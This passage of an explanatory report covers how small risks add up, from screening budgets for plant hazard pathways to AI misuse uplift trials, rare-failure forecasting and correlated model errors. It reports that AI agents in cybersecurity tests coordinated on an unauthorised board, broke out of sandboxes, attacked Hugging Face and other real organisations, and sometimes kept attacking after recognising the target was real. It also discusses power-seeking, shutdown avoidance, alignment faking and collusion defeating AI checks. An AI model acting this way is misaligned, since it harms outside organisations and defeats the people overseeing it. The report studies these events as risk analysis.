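Analysts can avoid guessing N altogether by limiting the omitted remainder itself. They decide in advance how much risk they are willing to leave out, and then drop pathways only until they have used that amount up. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group the pathways that share a starting event, a barrier or another cause.
2. Estimate an upper bound on the frequency of each group, allowing for what its members share.
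3. Set a budget for the omitted remainder.
4. Drop the group with the smallest bound, then the next smallest, and stop before the sum of the bounds exceeds the budget.
5. Add the sum for the dropped groups to the reported total.

If analysts drop groups only while the sum of their upper bounds, Σuᵢ, stays within the budget B, the omitted total is also at most B. Here uᵢ is the upper bound for group i. Starting with the groups that have the smallest bounds lets analysts drop as many as possible.

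Here is an invented example with 30 pathways in six groups and a budget of 10⁻⁷ a year.

| Group | Pathways | Upper bound (per year) | Running sum (per year) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice at the water intake | 2 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Drop |
| Chemical spills on the road | 6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Drop |
| Dust storms | 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Drop |
| Smoke from forest fires | 4 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Drop |
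| Debris in the cooling water | 5 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Keep |
| Faults that rely on the same two barriers | 10 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Keep |

All 30 pathways are below 10⁻⁷ a year, so an analyst who screened each one against that threshold would drop them all and omit up to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Under the budget, the analyst drops 15 pathways and omits at most 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

An analyst who screened the AP1000's 17 meteorite ranges one at a time would drop 16 of them, with a combined frequency of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. If the dropped ranges could total no more than 10⁻⁸ a year, the analyst would drop only the 12 least frequent, which add up to 8.7 × 10⁻⁹, and keep five. Dropping one more would bring the total to more than 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

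Splitting the largest range into four would no longer remove it, because the analyst would still drop the same 12 ranges and keep all four pieces. Finer splitting might let the analyst use the rest of the budget, but never exceed it.

Analysts can set the budget for omitted risk from the safety goal. If a plant's goal is 10⁻⁴ a year and its modelled risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵, leaving out another 10⁻⁶ does not threaten the goal. If its modelled risk is 9.95 × 10⁻⁵, the omitted 10⁻⁶ would put the total above the goal. Analysts should set the budget before they see the list of pathways, because anyone who sets it afterwards can make it just large enough to drop an inconvenient group.

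The budget makes better use of the available risk than an equal division of the target, because a hundred almost negligible hazards can share a small part of it and leave the rest for a larger one. However, somebody has to keep a running total of the risk. Under equal division, a company that makes aircraft brakes can work to a limit of 10⁻⁹ without knowing anything about the navigation system. This is a strong practical reason to divide the target when hundreds of suppliers build one machine.

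### What a budget costs and what it misses

Every group needs an upper bound, including groups that analysts would otherwise dismiss in a sentence. The bound is zero for hazards that cannot occur at the site, such as a storm surge far inland. For a hazard that is possible but seems unimportant, analysts have to justify a numerical bound instead of relying on a judgement that it is unimportant.

Pessimistic bounds are quicker to produce, but they use up the budget faster. If every bound in the table of 30 pathways were twice as high, the analyst could drop only three groups instead of four. Analysts may then have to refine some bounds, doing part of the work that screening was supposed to save.

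The IAEA warns that adding pessimistic bounds to realistic estimates can also misrepresent where a plant's risk comes from. Reporting the dropped groups on a separate line avoids most of this problem, because readers can then see that, for example, up to 8 × 10⁻⁸ a year comes from rough upper bounds.

A budget is also only as reliable as the bounds. All 12 of the dropped meteorite ranges depend on the same formula for how often objects hit the Earth. If the formula gave only a third of the true frequency for those sizes, the analyst would have omitted 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year and exceeded the budget without knowing it. Analysts can partly guard against this by limiting each group of pathways that depends on one assumption to a fraction of the budget.

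A running sum omits any pathway that nobody listed, but some upper bounds can cover such pathways if analysts set them at a point that many pathways must pass through. For example, a plant's record of lost outside power includes every cause of past losses, predicted or not. Multiplying the frequency of those losses by the chance that the backups fail gives an estimate that doesn't depend on a complete list of causes. However, the record must be long enough to include the rare causes, and the backups must be as reliable after an unforeseen event as after an ordinary one. Neither condition would hold for a rare flood that cut off outside power and also disabled the backup generators.

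## How do small AI misuse risks add up?

An AI developer may have millions of users, nearly all of whom will never try to hurt anyone. Each person who might try is the start of a separate pathway, so an estimate of total misuse risk has to add up people and attempts as well as methods. For one kind of harm, the expected number of successful attacks is:

attacks per year = Σ aᵢ × sᵢ

Here aᵢ is the number of attempts person i makes in an average year, and sᵢ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each kind of harm needs its own sum. To combine the sums, an analyst needs a common measure such as deaths or money lost, because a fraud and an epidemic can't count equally.

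### Ten thousand people at one in a million

Suppose 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Together they have about a 1 percent chance per year. If an AI system triples everyone's chance, each person's is still only three in a million, but the total rises to about 3 percent per year, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years rises from about 10 percent to 26 percent.

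Nobody could directly measure a rise from one in a million to three in a million, because a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting it would need roughly eight million people in each group. Researchers instead test whether AI helps people with some of the steps, and then have to judge how much that help would matter in a real attack.

AI could also lead more people to attempt misuse. If it doubled the number of attempts and tripled the success rate, the number of successful attempts would rise sixfold, but a test of skill would measure only the tripling.

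The risk may also be very unevenly spread. Suppose ten skilled people account for half of the original 1 percent and the other 9,990 people account for the rest. An AI system that triples the chance for either group alone raises the total to 2 percent. If it does so only for the ten skilled people, a developer that tested only novices would see no effect.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

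Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to ask whether biological attacks are more likely to come from many people with few resources or a few actors with a lot. An actor has to get through N independent steps between intending harm and causing it. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, so it is low for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. The number of actors falls as their power rises, following a power law. The expected number of successes from actors with power x is therefore proportional to:

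n(x) × p(x)^N

where n(x) is the number of actors and p(x) is their chance of passing one step.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. There are 10,000 weak actors with a 10 percent chance of passing each step and ten strong actors with a 90 percent chance, and each actor tries once.

| Number of steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
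| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.2% |

When an attack takes many steps, strong actors account for most successful attacks even though weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. *Who Should We Fear More* also finds, as its main result, that a powerful actor would probably be responsible if an attack happened, but that weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. In the table, removing two of six steps multiplies weak actors' chance of success by a hundred and strong actors' by only about 1.2.

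Small improvements can also compound. If AI doubled the weak actors' chance of passing each of six steps, their expected successes would rise 64-fold, from 0.01 to 0.64.

The table assumes that strong actors are as willing to try as weak ones, which may be wrong because governments and established scientists usually have more to lose. If each strong actor were a thousand times less likely to try than each weak one, weak actors would account for more than 99 percent of successes in the four-step case. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the view that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced actors, that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technical limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. This is compatible with the model, since wider access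 would make the steps fewer or easier. It is still unclear how far AI will do that and how many people want to cause such harm.

Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. Suppose an actor has a 50 percent chance of passing each of five steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a sixth. Help that made the five easier steps certain would raise the overall chance of success 32-fold, while help that made the hard step certain would raise it a thousandfold. Analysts therefore can't infer much about total risk from evidence that AI helps with one part of a task unless they know which part is hardest.

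### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, many experts thought the physical laboratory work would be the hardest step for a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help with this work. In summer 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not LLMs, and the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

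The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still add to the risk, since the trial was too small to rule this out. With only nine successes in total, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting success by three-quarters and with LLMs more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

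Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the other group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of a positive effect at about 86 percent.

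If the same ratios applied to the 10,000 people in the first example, their total risk would rise from 1 percent a year to about 1.4 percent, with a range of 0.7 to 2.6 percent. Assuming no effect would keep the risk at 1 percent, which is within that range but fairly unlikely, because the evidence leans toward some help. The calculation is only an illustration, since success at a laboratory task is far short of a successful attack. But any misuse assessment would have the same problem if it treated "no significant difference" as zero for many groups of people and kinds of harm.

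The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based biology problems. The trial found no effect that large in the laboratory, which is what we would expect if physical work were the hardest step.

That explanation now looks incomplete. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. Some participants who seemed to lack laboratory skill had actually started from a bad plan. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect. Nobody appears to have published one yet.

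A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. He also stresses that this one covered only novices, and that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run. The lack of expert teams is a large gap, since strong actors may account for much of the total risk.

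Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts how the trial affected their view of the overall danger. Before they saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent. Among the 65 who answered again afterwards, it was 0.2 percent. When they considered an imaginary trial in which LLMs made novices five times as successful, their median estimate roughly doubled. An increase smaller than fivefold makes sense, because their estimates included laboratory accidents and attacks by people who don't need an LLM's help. These estimates are opinions, but they are a more reasonable basis for a total than assuming the risk is zero.

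### Counting real attempts

Records of actual misuse could show how many attempts are made, which skills trials cannot measure, but few figures are public so far. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, according to Enikos.gr (2026), a Greek news site summarising a New York Times analysis. Some worrying requests seemed to come from state laboratories, which fits Sandberg and Nelson's concern about powerful actors.

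An analyst can't work out a rate from a few blocked attempts. They would also need to know how many attempts the company missed, how many people turned to another model and how many would have failed anyway. For common crimes such as fraud, police and bank records can give a total without a complete list of methods, but it is then hard to tell which cases involved AI. For catastrophes, there are too few cases to estimate a rate this way.

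### Attackers choose their pathway

An attacker may well choose a method because nobody is guarding against it. The US Department of Homeland Security ran into this problem with its first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk and, according to the National Academies, in effect evaluated each one separately. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a particular target, choose a particular pathogen, acquire it and so on, much as they would for a series of equipment failures, even though a pump doesn't fail more often because engineers have stopped watching it.

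A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and called for major changes. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of its members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) object that multiplying so many small probabilities makes every threat look minor. They argue that if the method had been applied to the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to it choosing planes as the weapon, and the result would have seemed insignificant.

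Any one specific attack is unlikely in advance, so multiplying probabilities is not the whole problem. As with the meteorite ranges, the mistake is to dismiss combinations of target and method one at a time instead of adding up their probabilities. If a 5 percent yearly chance of a major attack is spread over 100 targets and ten methods, each combination averages only 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The committee also objected that the 2006 assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. Real attackers can look at the defences and the likely results before they decide. This objection applies even to an analyst who adds up all the risks.

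Suppose one group makes an attempt every ten years on average and always picks the method most likely to work.

| Method | Chance of success at first | After defenders guard against A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% |
| B | 8% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 5% |

At first the group always chooses A, so successful attacks happen 0.01 times a year. After defenders guard against A, the group switches to B, and the frequency falls only to 0.008 a year. An analyst who looked only at past attempts would have screened out B and C because nobody had used them, and would have expected the frequency to fall to 0.001.

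Substitution can also make a total too high. If three teams each study one method and assume that the group will use it, their original estimates of 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005 a year add up to 0.023. This is more than twice the true figure, because adding them counts the same attempt three times. The same thing can happen when several AI developers each count the same would-be attacker as a user of their own model.

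To avoid this, an analyst can start from the number of attempts and divide them among the methods:

attacks per year = a × Σ qⱼ × sⱼ

Here a is the total number of attempts per year, qⱼ is the share that use method j, and sⱼ is that method's chance of success. Because the shares add up to one, the expected number of successes per year cannot exceed a times the highest success rate, no matter how many methods there are or how finely the analyst divides them. In the example, that limit is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year. The difficulty is estimating a, which may rise if a method becomes easier and attracts new people.

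The committee suggested several ways to model attackers who adapt. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 review, describes one with three stages. The defender invests in defences, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. In symbols, the defender looks for:

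min over d, max over a, min over m of [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)]

where d is the set of defences, a is now the attack, m is the response, D is the expected damage and M is the amount the response prevents. The model needs no estimate of how likely each attack is, because it works out which one the attacker would prefer.

The committee acknowledges that this is very cautious, because it assumes an attacker who sees the defences clearly and wants to cause as much damage as possible. Attackers with other aims would do less harm, and many people who try to misuse AI are probably less determined still. Some give up after one refusal instead of trying another route, and for them a safeguard removes nearly all the risk it targets. A realistic estimate would lie between fixed probabilities and perfect adaptation, and would assume that skilled actors adapt more than casual ones.

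### One set of safeguards for every user

People who misuse the same AI model face the same safeguards, even if they never meet. A weakness in those safeguards can therefore help all of them at once, much as a shared fault can disable several backup generators.

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year with a model, spread evenly over the year, and its safeguards normally stop 99 percent of them, so about ten get through. Now suppose the safeguards stop working for two weeks before the developer notices. About 38 attempts get through in those two weeks and ten in the rest of the year, so one short failure accounts for about 80 percent of the total. If people hear about the weakness and rush to use it, the share will be higher. An estimate based on the success rate in an ordinary week would leave out most of the risk.

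How long a weakness lasts depends partly on how the developer released the model. METR notes in its post that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one it has released and cannot take back. Safeguards also may not stop as much as developers hope. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

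The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough, according to *Silicon meets DNA* (2026), in the Hindustan Times. It recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of purchased materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Layers run by different organisations are less likely to fail together. For example, a company that sells laboratory materials can still check an order even if an AI model's safeguards have failed. Checks on materials also cover attackers who never used AI.

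### When the response runs out

Finally, misuse pathways draw on the same response capacity. Police, hospitals, security teams and AI developers' investigators can deal with only so many incidents at a time. In the committee's three-stage model, the defender can use only what it has already paid for. For example, a vaccine can limit the damage from an attack only if someone bought it beforehand.

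Small misuses can therefore do more harm together than their separate estimates suggest. Suppose a response team can handle five incidents a month, and any it can't reach that month go unanswered. If incidents happen independently, the results are:

| | Three incidents a month on average | Nine incidents a month on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than five in a month | 8% | 88% |
| Average number unanswered per month | 0.13 | 4.1 |

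A threefold rise in incidents causes a thirtyfold rise in unanswered ones. If an unanswered incident does ten times as much damage as one the team handles, total damage rises more than tenfold. An analyst who multiplied the old average damage per incident by the new number of incidents would expect damage only to triple.

Different kinds of incidents can compete for the same responders. A wave of AI-assisted fraud and a series of attacks on hospital computers might need the same investigators. Separate teams could assess the two threats and each find the capacity sufficient, because each team assumes the other threat won't be occupying the investigators. The same problem arises when two reactors rely on one portable generator. An attacker who understood this could also start many small incidents to keep responders busy before launching a larger one.

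Extra capacity can reduce the harm from many pathways at once, including ones nobody has listed. If the team in the example could handle ten incidents a month instead of five, the average number unanswered at the higher rate would fall from 4.1 to about 0.8.

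## How do rare AI failures add up?

AI systems can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. A chatbot may give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question. An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, may break into a system outside its assignment. Even if such failures are extremely rare in any one use, they may still happen often, because popular models handle billions of queries a day.

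If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each use, the chance that it happens at least once in a million uses is 63 percent, and the average number of failures is one. In a billion uses, the average is a thousand failures.

Ordinary testing can't confirm such low rates. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

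### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer on any one try. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A single trial shows only whether one answer was safe or harmful, so two queries that both look safe may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

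They then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are positive constants. Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to a larger number.

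In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by a third of its current value each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Riskiest share of queries | Elicitation probability is at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
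| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

If users send 100,000 such queries once each, the riskiest one has about a 1.7 percent chance of producing the harmful answer. The others add roughly 3 percentage points or more, mostly from the hundred or so queries just below it. A developer who looked only at the riskiest query would miss more than half of the total risk. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful answer.

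Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. They generated queries asking for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast how risky the worst query would be among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a lognormal distribution.

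Forecasts of the combined risk based on 1,000 test queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. A twentyfold error could easily put a risk on the wrong side of a threshold. But without a forecast, a developer who saw no failures in the test might make the worse mistake of treating the risk as zero.

The team also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, and measured how often the model then chose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the test made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage was therefore small where a developer would most need a forecast.

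The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users find new purposes for a model. The experiments also extrapolated at most a thousandfold beyond the test, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating a millionfold.

### One flaw in every copy

Users of the same model run copies of the same software, so the failures they see may not be independent. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of having a flaw that would make 0.1 percent of uses fail. The average failure rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, the same as before.

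| In a million uses | Independent failures | One possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 900 or more | Practically zero | 0.1% |

With the shared flaw, the developer will almost certainly see no failures, but in the unlucky case it will see about a thousand. A threshold on the average rate doesn't distinguish the two situations. The difference may not matter for minor errors, but if the failures are agents damaging computer systems, a thousand in one month could overwhelm the people who have to respond.

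A developer could dismiss this flaw because the model is 99.9 percent likely not to have it. But if there were 50 possible flaws of this kind, all independent, the model would have a 4.9 percent chance of having at least one, and the average would rise to 50 failures per million uses.

Testing works better against a shared flaw than against independent failures at the same average rate. If the flaw is present, 3,000 test uses have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If none of them fails, the chance that the model has the flaw drops from 0.1 percent to about 0.005 percent. These figures hold only if the flaw shows up in tests as often as in real use. If it appears only when agents run for days or can contact each other, no number of short tests of single agents will find it.

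### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. It meant to isolate them from each other, but some found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained access to private databases and software.

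These agents had much in common. About 95 percent were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had exercises with no permitted solution, a defect that ExploitGym's creators estimate affects 30 to 40 percent of the targets. All of them could reach the same internal software store, where they left their messages. In their written reasoning, many also made the same mistake of assuming that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a dishonest solution. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

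Besides sharing a cause, the agents influenced each other. Participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent of the agents on the board after one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

A developer who measured how often a single isolated agent attacks another company, then multiplied by the number of agents, would therefore have got far too low a figure. Treating the 700 attackers as 700 separate pieces of evidence about the model would be the opposite error, because they were all part of one event, like the three reactors at Fukushima. Nor is 700 out of 1,200 the failure rate for the whole experiment, since most agents in the experiment never used the board.

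Shared causes can end an incident as well as start one. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect something outside the agents shut them down.

The investigation also had a shared weakness, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues used the model because they had more than a thousand very long records to analyse. They noticed no deliberate deception in its work but could not rule it out.

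### One contractor and several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open in the test environment, which was built by Irregular, an outside testing company. After a wider review, Anthropic counted four incidents, all in tests that Irregular had built and that were accidentally connected to the internet.

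Meta and OpenAI also used Irregular. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular described this as the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). OpenAI reported a separate incident in an Irregular test on August 4, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* quotes Irregular as saying that it "unintentionally" gave the models internet access.

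Two other cases had different causes. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own systems, where agents escaped by exploiting an unknown weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its tests, but it had deliberately given the models internet access, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

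| Case | Who ran the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| Meta | Irregular | The same misconfiguration, according to Irregular |
| OpenAI, reported August 4 | Irregular | Accidental access |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Agents broke out |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Deliberate access |

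Willison (2026) notes that Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during a test by the contractor Irregular in May. The shared contractor makes it plausible that the same fault caused these incidents, but doesn't prove it.

For the tests at Irregular, much of the evidence points to one fault in one supplier's environment. Someone who counted each developer's incident separately might instead conclude that several companies had independently failed to contain their models. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. Once it was noticed, a single correction could protect every client.

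Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that average mixes different conditions. If only a tenth of the runs took place in the misconfigured environment, the rate there was about 1 in 2,350. Four of the six runs also used the same exercise, and they affected the same organisation because the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real website.

How far each model went depended on more than the open connection. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but the cases suggest that a model's own behaviour can sometimes be a second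 barrier.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Developers often use one AI model to check another. This protects only against errors that the checker doesn't also make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would agree 33 percent of the time.

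In a larger set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a weak checker with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

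Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, and a developer flags any question on which they disagree. If their errors are independent and each model picks at random among three wrong answers, both give the same wrong answer on 0.33 percent of questions. If they instead pick the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the share rises to 0.6 percent. It rises much further if the same questions are hard for both models. For example, if the second model is wrong on half the questions that the first gets wrong, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3 percent, nine times the first figure. The 60 percent figure therefore understates the problem for anyone relying on a second model, because it doesn't include how often both models are wrong on the same question.

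Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each pick a language model at random to screen job applicants and interview the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Some of this gap is reasonable, since any competent recruiter would reject an unsuitable applicant, but part of it could come from mistakes the models share.

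Exam questions and job applications are very different from catastrophic failures, and the models in the study are now old. The results are good evidence that using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, but they don't provide the number a risk assessment would need.

### Do alignment techniques fail for the same reasons?

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Developers can combine several, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask to what extent the techniques share weaknesses that could make them fail together.

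Dung and Mai examine seven techniques. Three fit easily into current training:

- training on people's ratings of a model's answers
- training on another AI's ratings
- weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

The other four are debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge; representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty; iterated amplification, in which people divide hard tasks among weaker AIs and train a stronger one on the results; and Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. They ask whether seven conditions could defeat each technique.

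| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad bad behaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
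| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| Developers won't accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

The paper's summary table leaves out uncertain entries, such as whether debate would cost too much. It also shows iterated amplification as free of pretence and collusion, although the paper's text treats both as possible.

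The three techniques that fit current training share nearly all their weaknesses. The two with the fewest technical weaknesses share an economic one, because competitive pressure might lead a company to reject both. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since each resists some conditions that could defeat the other. But they know of no highly capable general model trained with debate, and both techniques could still fail if training generalizes poorly.

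Dung and Mai call these judgements exploratory, and because each is only a yes or no, they don't show how strongly failures are linked. In an invented example, a condition has a 5 percent chance of arising. Three techniques each fail 80 percent of the time if it does and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't, with no other link between them. Each technique's overall chance of failure is 8.75 percent. Multiplying these chances as if the failures were independent gives a 0.07 percent chance that all three fail, but the true figure is 2.6 percent, about 38 times higher.

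Adding a fourth technique of the same kind lowers the chance of total failure only to 2.0 percent. Adding instead a technique that fails 20 percent of the time but is unaffected by the condition lowers it to 0.5 percent. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over one that is more reliable on its own. It is also a reason to consider monitoring and other outside controls, which their analysis leaves out and which may fail for different reasons than training methods do.

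### Many routes or many steps

People who estimate the total risk of an AI catastrophe disagree about how to combine the separate risks. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) argues that it is a mistake to focus only on an AI gaining enough power to dominate the world completely. A smaller advantage could be enough for a catastrophe, and an AI might get it through sudden gains in ability or in other ways. An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), describes four routes to a decisive advantage, including one in which people gradually hand over control because they benefit from doing so. An AI could follow more than one of these routes. If any one route is sufficient, the total risk is at least as large as the risk from the most likely route, and each further route can add to it.

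The opposing view is that each disaster scenario requires many steps to all happen. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* objected that Sotala had left out many of these steps. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Joseph Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI as an example of a model with many steps, in which the catastrophe can be no more likely than its least likely step. Its example of a view with many routes to catastrophe comes from Nate Soares, who replied to Carlsmith that disaster scenarios are both likely and numerous.

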